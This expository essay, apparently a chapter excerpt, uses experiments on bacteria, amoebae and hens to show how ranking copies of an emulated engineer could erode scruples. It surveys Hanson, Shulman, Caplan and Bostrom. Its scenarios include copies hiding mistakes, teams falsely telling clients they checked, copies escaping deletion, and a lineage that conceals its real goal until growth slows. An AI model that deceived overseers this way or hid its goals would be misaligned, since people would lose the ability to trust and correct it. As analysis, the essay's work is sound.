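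Merging would also remove the main obstacle that clonal interference poses to adaptation. Useful skills from different copies could combine in one mind, so output would rise faster. Merging would protect values that would otherwise disappear only because their lineage was outcompeted, but not a scruple that itself slowed the work. A shortcut one copy discovered could also spread to all the others within a day.

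### Abilities that nobody uses

The engineer's love for her daughter has no use in the company's ranking. The bacteria had unused abilities too, because they lived on glucose for decades and never needed to digest most other foods. *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (Cooper, 2000) reports that after 20,000 generations the bacteria could use a narrower range of foods, though they had rarely lost the ability to use a particular food completely.

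These declines have two obvious explanations. Under a trade-off, a mutation that improves growth on glucose directly damages some other ability. Under mutation accumulation, a mutation damages an unused ability without affecting growth on glucose, so selection doesn't remove it. In a paper published the same year, Cooper and Lenski favoured the trade-off because the declines came early, when fitness on glucose was rising fastest, and were similar across populations. If accumulation were responsible, populations with high mutation rates should also have lost much more than the others, but they lost only slightly more.

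The earlier work had used respiration as a sign of how well the bacteria used each food. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the test and found that respiration had also fallen on glucose, even though the bacteria were certainly growing better on it. They therefore measured growth directly.

At 20,000 generations, growth on the foods tested had improved in 165 cases and declined in 99, so adaptation to glucose had more often helped than harmed. By 50,000 generations, declines outnumbered improvements, 167 to 119. Populations with normal mutation rates still had more improvements than declines, 80 to 52. Populations with high mutation rates had 39 improvements and 115 declines, as expected if most of the damage came from accumulated mutations.

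Trade-offs explain some losses. *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations* (Cooper, Bennett and Lenski, 2001) reports that the bacteria had become worse at growing in extreme heat and cold, and that populations with high mutation rates were no worse affected than the others. Meyer and colleagues (2010) found that most of the six LTEE populations they tested had become completely resistant to a virus the bacteria had never encountered. The likely cause was a beneficial mutation that turned down an unused metabolic pathway and, as a side effect, blocked the virus.

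An unused ability can also survive because it depends on something useful. Grant reports in *Deconstructing the Correlated Nature of Ancient and Emergent Traits* that the bacteria could still grow without oxygen after 50,000 generations in which they had no need to, and that some had become better at it. The machinery for growing with and without oxygen overlaps, so selection for growth with oxygen helped to maintain growth without it.

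Each of these processes could affect the engineer's love for her daughter. If copies that think about the girl finish less work, there is a trade-off between love and output, and the love should weaken in every company, fastest while output is rising fastest. If thinking about her makes no difference to output, the love might still fade as the copies' memories change with disuse, and the copies that change most in other ways should lose the most. If instead the patience the engineer learned as a mother makes her better with junior colleagues, the work might help preserve her love.

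A company could look for these patterns, but a questionnaire about love could be wrong, as the respiration test was. That test had seemed reasonable for years, yet it gave the wrong answer for the one food where the right answer was known. Anyone who designs a test of copies' values should first try it on a case where they already know whether the value has changed.

### Lineages that mutate faster

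Six of the twelve *E. coli* populations evolved much higher mutation rates, often about a hundred times the original, because of defects in DNA repair genes. Such a defect is not useful in itself, and most of the extra mutations are harmful or make no difference. But a lineage that mutates more often is more likely to produce the next highly beneficial mutation, and when it does, the defect spreads along with that mutation.

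The population's fitness rose only a few per cent faster than that of the other populations, while the damage to its unused abilities was extensive. A company with a similar problem would see slightly better output and might have no other sign that anything was wrong.

The nearest equivalent in a copied mind would be a greater readiness to change. A copy that revises its habits quickly is more likely to find a faster way of working, and probably also more likely to revise its scruples. If it becomes a template for further copies, they inherit that readiness. Values would then vary more among copies with each round, and since the effect of selection is proportional to that variation, scruples could change faster and faster. Developers might also increase the readiness to change deliberately, by making an imitation model learn more from each month's work.

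High mutation rates did not evolve in every experiment. In *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* (2021), Johnson, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues saw no populations with greatly raised rates, and none of the long coexistence between lineages that occurs in the *E. coli* flasks. But a copy would benefit more directly from changing quickly. A bacterium that mutates faster gains no advantage until a beneficial mutation occurs, while a copy that learns faster can get better at its job within a month.

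### How copied workers differ from microbes

The LTEE populations shrink to about 5 million cells at each dilution and grow back to about 500 million. Maddamsetti and colleagues explain that a neutral mutation spreading by chance alone needs roughly as many generations to take over as there are cells. Even with 5 million cells, that would take about 2,000 years at the experiment's pace, so chance can't account for any of the takeovers.

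Chance matters much more for a company that keeps ten templates a month than it does for bacteria. Even if the ranking were pure luck, all ten templates would typically descend from a single copy running about a year and a half earlier. So the rule that successful traits converge may hold less well for copied workers.

The severity of pruning may matter in other ways. In a 2024 experiment described on the LTEE website, researchers varied how strongly they diluted *E. coli* cultures. Stronger dilution discards more of a population's variety but gives the survivors more generations in which to multiply. Selection was also different in the cultures that the researchers diluted only twofold. Similarly, if a company went from deleting half of its copies to deleting 99%, it would raise the selection intensity in the formula, but copies that expected almost certain deletion might also take risks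 or hide mistakes that they would otherwise have reported.

Useful changes are also much rarer in microbes than they would be in copied engineers. Levy and colleagues estimate that in each generation, about one yeast cell in a million gains a mutation that raises its fitness by more than 5%. A population of a thousand cells would wait about a thousand generations for one. Copied engineers wouldn't have to wait for random changes, because each copy could notice what clients and managers reward and practise it. Copies would therefore probably adapt to a score faster than the microbes adapted.

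Unlike the bacteria in the flasks, the copies could notice what was happening to them and resist it. An engineer might see from the monthly results that careless copies were winning and decide to keep checking her work anyway. She might warn the managers or try to persuade the other copies to do the same. This could slow the loss of conscientiousness, as long as the company didn't prune the copies that resisted.

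Finally, a value is harder to isolate than a gene. Researchers in the LTEE moved the evolved version of one gene, *spoT*, into the ancestor, which then grew faster and showed many of the changes in gene activity seen in its descendants. Nobody could move copy 412's loss of scruple into the original engineer to see what else it changed. Her honesty may depend on pride, habit, fear of being caught and affection for her colleagues, all at once.

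Leiby and Marx tested whether growth in bacteria declined more on foods whose digestion required more DNA that the bacteria didn't need for glucose, and found no significant relationship. By analogy, a value with many supports may not decay more easily than a simple one, though more could go wrong with it. It might even last longer, if the other supports could compensate when one weakened.

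## Cooperation and cheating in clonal microbes

An engineer who checks a colleague's calculations loses half an hour, and the colleague benefits. Much of what people want from human values is this willingness to give up an advantage for someone else's sake, or to decline one that would come at someone else's expense. Microbes have no such motives, but some help their neighbours to their own disadvantage, and biologists have bred them for hundreds of generations to find out when this cooperation lasts.

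### Why clones cooperate

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives alone in the soil and eats bacteria. When food runs out, about 10,000 amoebae gather into a slug that crawls towards heat and light. Roughly a fifth of them then die to form a stalk. The rest climb the stalk and become spores, which disperse more easily from the top.

If all the amoebae descend from one cell, the genes of those that die survive in the spores. In the 1960s, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours a sacrifice like this:

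$$rb > c$$

Here *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the total benefit to the others, and *r* is how closely the helper is related to them, from 0 for random members of the population to 1 for clones.

Suppose ten copies of the engineer work on a bridge together. A copy that checks the others' calculations loses 10 points from its monthly score and saves each of its nine colleagues 3 points, so *c* is 10 and *b* is 27. By Hamilton's rule, checking becomes more common if *r* is above 10/27, or about 0.37. The rule predicts which behaviour spreads but doesn't describe motives. The engineer, for example, helps colleagues who aren't related to her.

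Copies of one person might seem certain to pass this test. But relatedness has to hold at the gene that affects the behaviour, and a new mutant differs from its clones at exactly that gene. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007), in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, define a cheater's relatedness to its group as

$$r = \frac{p_y - p}{1 - p}$$

where *p* is the fraction of the whole population that carries the cheater gene and *p<sub>y</sub>* is the fraction in the cheater's own group.

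Now suppose 1% of the engineer's copies have stopped checking. If the company assigns copies to teams at random, the teammates of these copies are no more likely than any other copy to have stopped, so *p<sub>y</sub>* is also about 1% and *r* is zero. The copies still share a childhood, a profession and a daughter, but none of that protects the habit of checking. If each team descends from a single template, a copy that doesn't check has only teammates that don't check either, and *r* is 1.

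### Social behaviour that nothing rewards

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* also gathers when it starves and builds fruiting bodies, which are mounds of cells filled with spores. In an experiment published in 1998, Velicer, Kroos and Lenski grew it in shaken broth full of nutrients, where it did not need to do this. *MyxoEE-1*, a page about the experiment, describes how 12 populations recently descended from a single cell spent 1,000 generations in the broth. They lost much of their ability to glide, build fruiting bodies and make spores, though the losses took different forms in different populations.

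This resembles the decay of unused abilities in *E. coli*, but disuse may not fully explain it. *Hidden paths to endless forms most wonderful* (2022) analyses a later experiment in which *Myxococcus* also had plenty of food. Populations that swarmed over hard agar, using both of the bacterium's movement systems, largely kept the ability to build fruiting bodies. Populations on soft agar, where they used only one, tended to lose it. Populations that preyed on *E. coli* also kept much more of the ability than those that preyed on another species.

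A company that gave every copy solitary work might therefore end up with less helpful copies, even if it never rewarded selfishness. How much helpfulness the copies lost could depend on details of the work that seem unrelated to helpfulness, such as whether they still had to explain their designs to clients.

### Cheaters and collapse

Losing the ability to cooperate is different from exploiting others that still have it. In 2000, Velicer, Kroos and Lenski mixed strains that couldn't build proper fruiting bodies with their cooperative ancestor and starved the mixtures. Several of the strains from the broth made up a larger share of the spores than of the original mixture. Biologists call such variants cheaters because they gain from others' cooperation while contributing less. These strains hadn't been selected for cheating, since they hadn't needed to make spores in the broth. Their ability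 to exploit their ancestor was a side effect of adapting to the broth.

A cheater that depends on cooperators can die out if it replaces them. Fiegna and Velicer reported in 2003 that some *Myxococcus* cheaters persisted in mixed populations while others caused their own extinction. Other cheaters did well only when rare and lost to the cooperators above a certain frequency, so both survived.

Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* describes experiments, published by Fiegna and colleagues in 2006, in which most mixtures of cheaters and cooperators died out. One mixture collapsed but recovered, and a new strain appeared in it. This strain, which the researchers named Phoenix, cooperated and left more survivors than either of the original two.

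Phoenix descended from the cheater. According to *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs*, the cheater differed from its cooperative ancestor by 14 mutations, and Phoenix had one more. That mutation disabled a small RNA molecule that had been preventing the cheater from building fruiting bodies, so Phoenix regained the behaviour without returning to the ancestor's genome.

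A workforce might recover in a similar way. If nobody checks anything, bridges start to fail, and some copy may discover that clients now pay well for checked work. Its successors would check welds as carefully as the engineer did, perhaps for different reasons. But a company shouldn't count on this, since most of the bacterial populations that collapsed never recovered.

### Mixed groups and clonal groups

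In 2011, Kuzdzal-Fick, Fox, Strassmann and Queller tested whether low relatedness would undermine cooperation in *Dictyostelium*. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) describes their design. The 2011 team founded 24 lines from one clone and grew them for 31 rounds, or about 290 generations. In each round they thoroughly mixed a million spores, spread them on a new plate, and let them grow and form fruiting bodies. A new cheater would therefore usually land among cooperators.

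By the end of the experiment, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor when mixed with it. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form fruiting bodies by themselves, and in the worst line 69% could not. All of these clones came from one cell, so having a single founder long ago had not prevented cheating from evolving.

To test whether the mutants had spread by growing faster rather than by cheating, Walker and colleagues ran a parallel experiment in which the amoebae never reached the social stage. Clones that couldn't form fruiting bodies barely increased, so any advantage they had must have come mainly from the social stage.

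The 2011 study had no matching set of lines evolved at high relatedness, so the researchers used the mutation rate to estimate what would happen in such lines. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* explains that they kept 90 lines going by repeatedly picking one amoeba at random, so that harmful mutations could accumulate. After almost a thousand generations, or roughly 90,000 line-generations in total, every line could still form fruiting bodies, so the true rate of losing that ability is probably below one in 30,000 per generation. The researchers calculated that a colony grown from one cell could double at least 100 times before cheaters became a problem, so even a colony with as many cells as a blue whale would be safe.

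Gilbert and colleagues studied a cheater, a mutant without a working *fbxA* gene. It beat normal amoebae in every mixture they tried, up to 75% mutants. However, groups with more mutants produced fewer spores, and mutants alone produced few or none. From these two effects, they calculated that the mutant couldn't invade a population if relatedness was above about 0.25. They measured a relatedness of 0.975 within wild fruiting bodies. They also grew 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies and found no clone that had trouble forming fruiting bodies.

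Relatedness can also affect which strains win for reasons other than cheating. Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010), in *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, mixed eight wild strains of the same amoeba and kept 12 populations at each level of relatedness. One strain won in every population at high relatedness and three did well at low relatedness, but cheating didn't explain the difference. Similarly, if a company changed how it grouped its copies, different copies might win without having exploited the others.

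In the most direct comparison, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016, *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*) started eight lines of the fungus *Neurospora crassa* from a normal strain and eight from a mutant whose colonies can't fuse. Normal colonies merge into a shared network through which cell nuclei can move, so a nucleus can get into the spores while contributing little to the network. A colony that can't fuse has to live on what its own nuclei contribute.

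The researchers transferred 1% of the spores to fresh tubes 31 times, over about 205 generations. Spore production didn't change significantly in the lines that couldn't fuse, but it fell in all eight lines that could, to a third of the original level on average. All eight contained cheaters. One type of cheater produced about 1/64 as many spores as the ancestor when grown alone, yet did well in mixtures, mainly by reducing its cooperative neighbours' spore production.

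The two sets of lines came from different strains, so something other than fusion might have caused the difference between them. To test this, Bastiaans and colleagues made two of the cheaters compete with a strain they couldn't fuse with, and the cheaters' advantage largely disappeared. They still didn't do as badly as their poor growth alone would predict, perhaps because they could feed on substances that leaked from their neighbours. High relatedness protected the average yield of the lines that couldn't fuse, but low-yielding types still appeared in three of those eight lines and made up about half of the population in one.

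All 16 lines, including the eight that declined, passed through single spores at every transfer. Such a bottleneck therefore protects cooperation only if each new group then stays separate. If a company started every copy from a carefully chosen template but let all the copies pool their work, it would repeat the arrangement in which the eight lines declined.

Comparisons between species fit this pattern. *Group Formation Relatedness and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (2013) found that 9 of 12 lineages whose cells form clonal groups had evolved bodies they can't live without. None of the five lineages that may form mixed groups had done so. Seventeen lineages is a small sample, and they differ in many other ways, but an exception could have evolved at any point over millions of years.

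### How a single founder exposes a cheater

The example of the engineers on the bridge shows why refounding works. The table uses the same numbers as before, so a copy that neither gives nor receives help scores 100.

| Team of ten | Score of each copy that checks | Score of each copy that doesn't | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All check | 117 | – | 117 |
| Nine check, one doesn't | 114 | 127 | 115.3 |
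| None check | – | 100 | 100 |

Within a mixed team, the copy that doesn't check outscores its colleagues by 13 points. If the company ranks all thousand copies individually and keeps the best, this copy becomes a template. If its successors then join new mixed teams, they outscore their colleagues again, and the average score falls towards 100 as fewer copies check.

If the company instead builds an entire team from that template, nobody in the team checks, so its members have no one else's checking to exploit. They average 100, while teams founded by a copy that checks average 117. The company now deletes the free-riders' team, even though it has never measured or asked whether anyone checks.

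Each refounding therefore makes more of a behaviour's effects on others fall on individuals that share it. The same happens in the amoebae's fruiting bodies in the wild, where an *fbxA* mutant would mostly be among other mutants and leave hardly any spores.

### Hens selected by the cage

The same change in selection has worked on animals with far more complicated behaviour. Laying hens in crowded cages peck at each other's feathers and sometimes kill and eat one another. In 1982, the geneticist William Muir began breeding hens for life in such cages. Muir housed each group of hens with the same father in one cage, then kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports the results:

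| Measure | Early in the experiment | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived in a year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, the selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens in individual cages, where no other hen could peck them. Muir concluded that farmers might no longer need to trim these hens' beaks.

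Better care could explain some of the improvement over earlier generations. But *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes a direct comparison that started from the same stock. When breeders selected individual hens for survival and eggs, survival got worse and annual egg production fell. The birds lost feathers to pecking, and more of them died from cannibalism.

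A hen can lay many eggs because she is a good layer or because she keeps other hens away from the food, and breeders can't tell which from her egg count alone. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* makes a similar point about scientists. It argues that institutions should evaluate them partly as groups, because a researcher's individual record leaves out their effects on colleagues.

In the quail experiment, Muir and colleagues tested how much it matters that cage-mates are relatives. They bred quail for weight at 43 days, in cages of 16. They ranked all the birds with the same statistical method, but housed families together in one half of the experiment and separated them in the other. The method uses relatives' records to judge each bird, so when relatives share a cage, it also gives some weight to the whole cage's performance. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in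 family cages and by 0.13 grams in mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6% and 8.5%, respectively.

They also estimated that breeders could get nearly the best possible response by giving the group's performance 20% of the weight in each bird's score. If anything similar were true of copied engineers, a company could keep most of its individual ranking and still remove much of the reward for exploiting colleagues. But the 20% figure depends on how strongly quail affect each other's growth, and nobody knows the equivalent for engineers.

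### Scoring copies one by one or in teams

Low relatedness in the microbe experiments corresponds to a company scoring copies individually on work they produce together. A copy can then raise its own score by taking the easy part of a job, leaving its own mistakes for others to find, or claiming credit for a shared design. Individual scoring would not create these opportunities if every copy worked alone on separate jobs.

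The company could imitate the bottleneck by dividing its thousand copies into a hundred teams of ten, each started from a single template. At the end of the month, it would choose one copy from each of the ten best teams and use each as the template for ten new teams.

How the company chose the copy would matter. Cheater mutations in *Dictyostelium* are extremely rare, but a copy can work out in an afternoon that nobody notices whether it checks. Suppose that one copy in fifty learns this each month. About 18% of teams would then contain at least one free-rider. Many of these teams would still win, because one free-rider lowers its team's average only from 117 to 115.3, which luck could easily offset. If the company founded new teams from each winning team's highest scorer, it would choose the free-rider almost every time, and close to 18% of the new teams would consist entirely of free-riders.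 If it chose the founder at random, only about 2% would. The company would delete most of those teams a month later either way, but choosing the highest scorer would keep producing them.

Free-riding could also spread inside a team during the month, because teammates who see a copy leave early can decide to do the same. A cheating cell has to divide to become more common in its group. The calculation that a whale-sized colony of amoebae could withstand cheating assumes that cheaters arise rarely and spread by reproduction, and neither assumption holds for minds that learn.

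Team scoring has another drawback. The company now starts each round from ten copies when it could have used a hundred, so values that don't affect output would drift about three times as far by chance. Breeders have the same problem. Muir and colleagues consider selecting whole families unsustainable in the long run because it discards too much genetic variety.

Team scoring protects only the kinds of restraint that raise a team's score. Checking survives because it helps the other nine copies finish their work. The engineer's love for her daughter doesn't help with the bridge, so team scoring doesn't protect it, even though every copy shares it.

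### Punishment and outsiders

Copies could also deal with free-riders themselves. If nine engineers noticed that the tenth never checked anything and stopped checking its work in return, its score would fall from 127 to 100, below theirs, so free-riding would no longer give it an advantage even under individual scoring. This would work only if the copies could see who does what and the company didn't count the time they spend investigating as lost output.

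Microbes can also evolve defences against cheaters. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes laboratory *Myxococcus* that evolved to suppress the cheaters that had exploited them, and a *Pseudomonas* species that makes cyanide, which its cheaters cannot break down because they lack the enzyme. Bacteria need many generations to evolve such a defence against a particular cheater, whereas people can agree on a new rule at a meeting. But people can also use the same abilities to hide what they are doing, or to agree as a team to stop checking and tell the client that they checked.

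A copy that cheats may find other copies of the same person especially easy to exploit, since it knows what they will overlook. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* reports a similar pattern in *Myxococcus*, in which a defective mutant that can cheat its parent strain may fail against cooperators that evolved separately. A team that includes a few different people might therefore catch a cheater sooner, although mixing teams would weaken the protection that comes from founding each one on a single template.

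Groups that cooperate well internally can still harm outsiders. *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium* tested nine natural strains of *Myxococcus*, each of which formed fruiting bodies well on its own. In most pairwise mixtures, at least one strain harmed the other, and some mixtures died out.

Those strains came from places far apart, but hostility can also develop among close relatives. Taylor's *Evolution of Kin Discrimination* describes *Myxococcus* lines that descended from a common ancestor, evolved separately in the laboratory, and began to discriminate against one another. The trait seems to have arisen spontaneously, which made some biologists question whether it was an adaptation.

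A company that ranks teams against each other could easily reward this too, since a team can win by doing better work or by withholding a safety warning from the team next door. Muir's hens had little chance to harm other families because each family had its own cage. Engineering teams share clients, suppliers and a city, and a team of ten copies who never let each other down could still agree to use cheaper steel.

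## What competition among copied workers would reward

Selection could make the engineer's copies more or less scrupulous, depending on what employers and clients would pay for once workers were copies. Economists and philosophers have been forecasting this since the 1990s without data on copied workers. They reason from standard economics, from what productive people are like today, and from what is cheap to do with software.

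### Wages at the cost of hardware

In 1994, Hanson illustrated the basic mechanism with a hypothetical contract lawyer whose mind has become software. She doesn't mind whether more copies of her exist, and somebody offers to pay for one. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. If wages are high, she agrees even if the copy starts out in debt for its own hardware. The same reasoning applies to every further copy, so copying continues until contract lawyers earn only the minimum she would accept. Lawyers who want more than that lose their jobs, and the profession ends up larger than before, with copies of her making up a large fraction of it.

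In *The Age of Em* (2016), as quoted by Econlib, Hanson predicts that wages for emulated minds, or "ems", could eventually fall to about the cost of the computers that run them. Even rare skill would earn little extra, because the most skilled em would be as easy to copy as any other. The prediction assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they don't organise to keep wages up.

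At such wages, a small difference in output can decide which copies keep running. Suppose an hour of computer time costs $10 and one of the engineer's copies earns exactly $10 in that hour. A rival lineage that produces 2% more earns $10.20, so it can offer $10.10 for the same hour. The engineer's copy can't match the offer and stops running. Today, an engineer who is 2% slower than a colleague might miss a bonus. Real markets would be less exact, since clients stay with workers they know and newcomers need time to learn a job. But Hanson expects an emulation economy to replace inefficient arrangements "more aggressively and more easily" than ours does, in another passage quoted by Econlib.

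This competition would select first among people, then among each person's copies. Hanson expects most of the population to come very quickly from the few capable people who would work for the lowest wages and who value life even when it is hard. After that, values could change only as fast as a person's values shift with age or under extreme circumstances. Investors would speed up the process by lending to people with extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. If pliable people win, the copies would also start out unusually easy to change, a little like the bacteria that evolved higher mutation rates.

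Hanson expects that, in the long run, the winning lineages will be those that earn the most and reinvest it best. People who are reluctant to copy themselves would lose out, and so would people who make copies just because they like having them. Copies would give up what Hanson calls "frills", consumption that doesn't raise productivity enough to cover its cost, but they would not become as poor as possible. The desire to raise children may be the hardest to lose, although a child would be a poor investment when an adult copy can start work at once.

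### Conscientious or docile

In a talk about his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that most emulations would be copies of the few hundred humans who are most productive in the new economy. They would tend to be smart, conscientious, married, religious and workaholic, with a mental age of about 40 or 50. He describes these as weak predictions, based on how productive people differ from others today.

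If conscientious people do better at work, conscientiousness might increase output, and competition would make the engineer's copies more careful. But a trait that helps some people outperform others may not separate copies of one person. Conscientious people might do well because they turn up on time and finish what they start, and all of the engineer's copies already do that. The copies that outperform the others could be those that finish early by skipping a check.

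Hanson has three reasons for thinking that the copies would stay recognisably human. They inherit their desires, even those that no longer serve any function, from evolution's "spaghetti code", as he calls it in the interview with Horgan. He also assumes that an emulation is a black box, which its owner can copy, erase, start, stop, speed up or slow down, but not edit. Finally, people have adapted to strange conditions before. Religion and strong pressure to conform helped foragers accept property, marriage, war and far greater inequality when they became farmers. Hanson expects poor emulations to return to something like farmers' attitudes. The engineer's copies could therefore become devout and deferential, which would be normal by historical standards but quite unlike her.

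Copied workers might not even feel overworked. In one of Hanson's examples, a plumber remembers working two hours a day for 20 years. Every morning, the plumber splits into a thousand copies that each do a two-hour job, and only one of them continues to the next day. About 99% of the plumber's running time is spent working, but the surviving copy remembers mostly leisure. This arrangement would also slow value drift, because the other 999 copies pass nothing on. If a client shouts at one copy, the next day's plumber probably won't be affected.

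The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) predicts a much worse outcome, in which most emulations would effectively be slaves "with little human personality". He argues that most people wouldn't regard them as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Their owners could choose docile brains to copy. Employers normally have trouble knowing how much a worker could achieve, which limits what they can extract by force. An owner of copies could run a few dozen under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then threaten all the others with pain if they do less. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humans.

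Another Econlib (2016) post applies the same objection to Hanson's own assumptions. If employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity, they would presumably pick the most "robot-like" people.

Hanson replies in the talk that when free workers earn only subsistence wages, a slave costs about as much as a free worker, so owning one brings little advantage. The first emulations would also have to come from volunteers, who would need to expect not to be enslaved. A reader of Caplan's post argued that if an owner checks on copies once a day and the copies run a thousand times faster than people, they experience almost three years between checks. The owner's information would stay useful only if their work were very uniform, and managers left alone that long would be hard to control.

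The engineer's conscientiousness and docility would usually lead her to do the same thing, since a docile engineer checks welds when her manager tells her to. The two traits conflict when the manager wants to skip the check. Competition would favor the more conscientious copy if clients could detect bad work and punish the company for it. If the damage took 20 years to appear, or fell on people who weren't clients, the more obedient copy would probably score higher.

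### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman thinks the greatest productivity gains would come from being able to delete copies without objection. Tiredness, distraction and boredom lower a person's output, and people do no work while asleep. A company could save the engineer's state regularly and find the moment when she works best, perhaps at 9:40 on a Tuesday after a good night's sleep. For each short job, it would start a copy from that state, let it finish, and delete it. For a longer job, one copy could read the documents first, and the company would then save its state and start other copies from it to do the various parts. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour.

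The company could also improve the engineer by experiment. It might teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, and use the best as the template for the next generation. It could also alter the software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most such alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so the method depends on deleting the failed copies and reusing their computers.

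A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would rather escape than be part of either scheme. But some people might not see deletion as death. Hanson compares it to forgetting a party because you were too drunk, since the copy loses only the time since its last saved state. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier might accept death.

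Even a selfish person would have a reason to make her copies less selfish towards one another. Before she splits into two copies, she cares equally about both future selves, so she does best if each later values the other as much as itself. Shulman expects people to use training to bring this about.

If low wages mean that even a modest advantage lets one lineage of copies outbid another for hardware, the severalfold advantage of accepting deletion would soon drive self-concerned workers out of existence. Self-sacrificing groups of related copies, which Shulman calls superorganisms, would then dominate an unregulated market. A superorganism could also limit its own copying without help from the law, keep its prices up, and spend the profits on more experiments.

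A country could ban all this, but if economies doubled every few weeks, the ban might soon leave it far behind its rivals. Shulman also imagines a war in which the side that strikes first wins but loses 90% of its population to retaliation. Ordinary people would see that as a disaster, but a superorganism could rebuild the lost members from saved states and might treat the loss as routine.

The engineer's scruple could survive under Shulman's forecast, because the copies need the right attitude to their own deletion but their other values could be almost anything. Values might be unusually stable inside a successful superorganism, because members could agree to stop running before their values had time to change. The danger is that one person's values, good or bad, would gain enormous power. Shulman thinks the same arrangement could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian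 state.

Hanson disputes most of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argues that in both evolution and human organisations, winning systems often have strongly shared values on a small scale but much less on a large one. People share more values within a team than within a firm, and more within a firm than within a nation. Finding and removing differences in values might take a lot of resources, especially if values aren't a small, separate part of a mind. Even minds with identical values can coordinate badly.

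Hanson also thinks that repeatedly starting from one saved state would sacrifice specialisation. If one copy of the engineer learns bridges and another learns tunnels, it may be impossible to merge them. The copy with the best average across both tasks could be worse at each task than the copy that specialises in it. A company that went back to the saved state would lose both specialists' innovations. Evolution has already shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so making them even more loyal could also make them less mentally agile.

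Hanson thinks most of the gains would come from property rights, contracts and trade. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to have its life end when it could no longer pay for itself. Farmers long lived with a similar risk of starvation. An economy of emulations would already need property rights to stop unrelated copies from robbing or enslaving one another, and applying the same rights among copies of one person would require little more.

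Such a contract, like the earlier coin toss between two copies, gives the loser a strong reason to break it. Somebody has to enforce it, and enforcement costs less with copies that don't mind deletion, so competition should favour them in a market where a 2% difference matters. Hanson accepts that selection would somewhat favour copies who end their lives peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would need.

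Hanson and Shulman disagree about how far the change would go, but both expect copies to become less attached to their own survival. This would both help and hurt the employers Caplan describes, because such a copy is less likely to rebel but harder to threaten with deletion. For everyone else, a copy that didn't care about its survival could be easier to switch off if it misbehaved, but also easier for a government to send to war.

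### Activities that nobody pays for

Bostrom suggests that an economy of copies might not reward the things people do for their own sake, such as joking, playing games, dancing, falling in love, raising children and talking about philosophy. We enjoy them because the desire for them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Copies might compete better by doing something else, perhaps endless drab work that improves "the eighth decimal" of some measure of output. The workers might still be conscious, but they would have little of what makes life good.

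In Bostrom's other scenario, even consciousness disappears. Uploads learn to connect parts of their minds to parts of other people's, and a market in mental functions develops. A copy rents arithmetic from one company and language from another, and eventually pays a third to make its decisions. Copies that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, and rivals gradually displace them. The result could be a rich and very intelligent society with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

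Bostrom doesn't claim that either scenario will happen, only that past progress gives us little reason to rule them out. The need to show off might not preserve play and art among copies. Much animal display, such as the peacock's tail, which shows that its owner is healthy, exists to attract mates, and copies don't need mates. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also give better evidence of its qualities than a poem could.

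Hanson agrees that copies would lose some inessential traits, but thinks people underestimate how much of human nature is useful. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, he points out that workers who take breaks are more productive, however motivated they are. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Love and sex help people form and maintain relationships, and workers who attend to relationships often do better than those who attend only to their tasks.

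This reply is more persuasive about breaks than about love, because anyone can measure output with and without breaks. Relationships help at work partly because employers can't observe everything, so people rely on colleagues they know and like. A copy whose colleagues are all copies of itself may have less need to win their trust. The engineer's love for her daughter might still make her patient with junior colleagues, but her copies may not have any. The peak-state method would also remove the need for most breaks, since each copy stops running before it gets tired.

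Bostrom's scenario could be a disaster even if people who enjoy life survived in the same numbers, because everyone else might multiply until those people controlled only a tiny share of the world's resources. Bostrom doubts that a free market would prevent this. Powerful rivals might steal from people who enjoy life or take control of the government, and some of those people's descendants would stop caring about fun. Millions of people might want such lives to continue, but each could leave it to the others to pay. Bostrom suggests taxing the outsourcing of thought and subsidising minds that live well. This would require worldwide coordination, because any country that did it alone would fall behind.

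### Copies that can wait

All of these forecasts assume that a copy with unprofitable values behaves less profitably. A copy that plans far enough ahead might not.

Suppose one lineage of engineers wants only to have as many copies as possible, while another wants to build free hospitals. The second lineage knows that a bigger share of the economy will let it build more hospitals later, so it works as hard as the first, reinvests everything and builds no hospitals yet. Remembering its goal takes up very little of a mind, so the goal hardly slows it down, and the two lineages score the same on output. When growth slows, both hold the same share of the economy, and the second lineage starts building.

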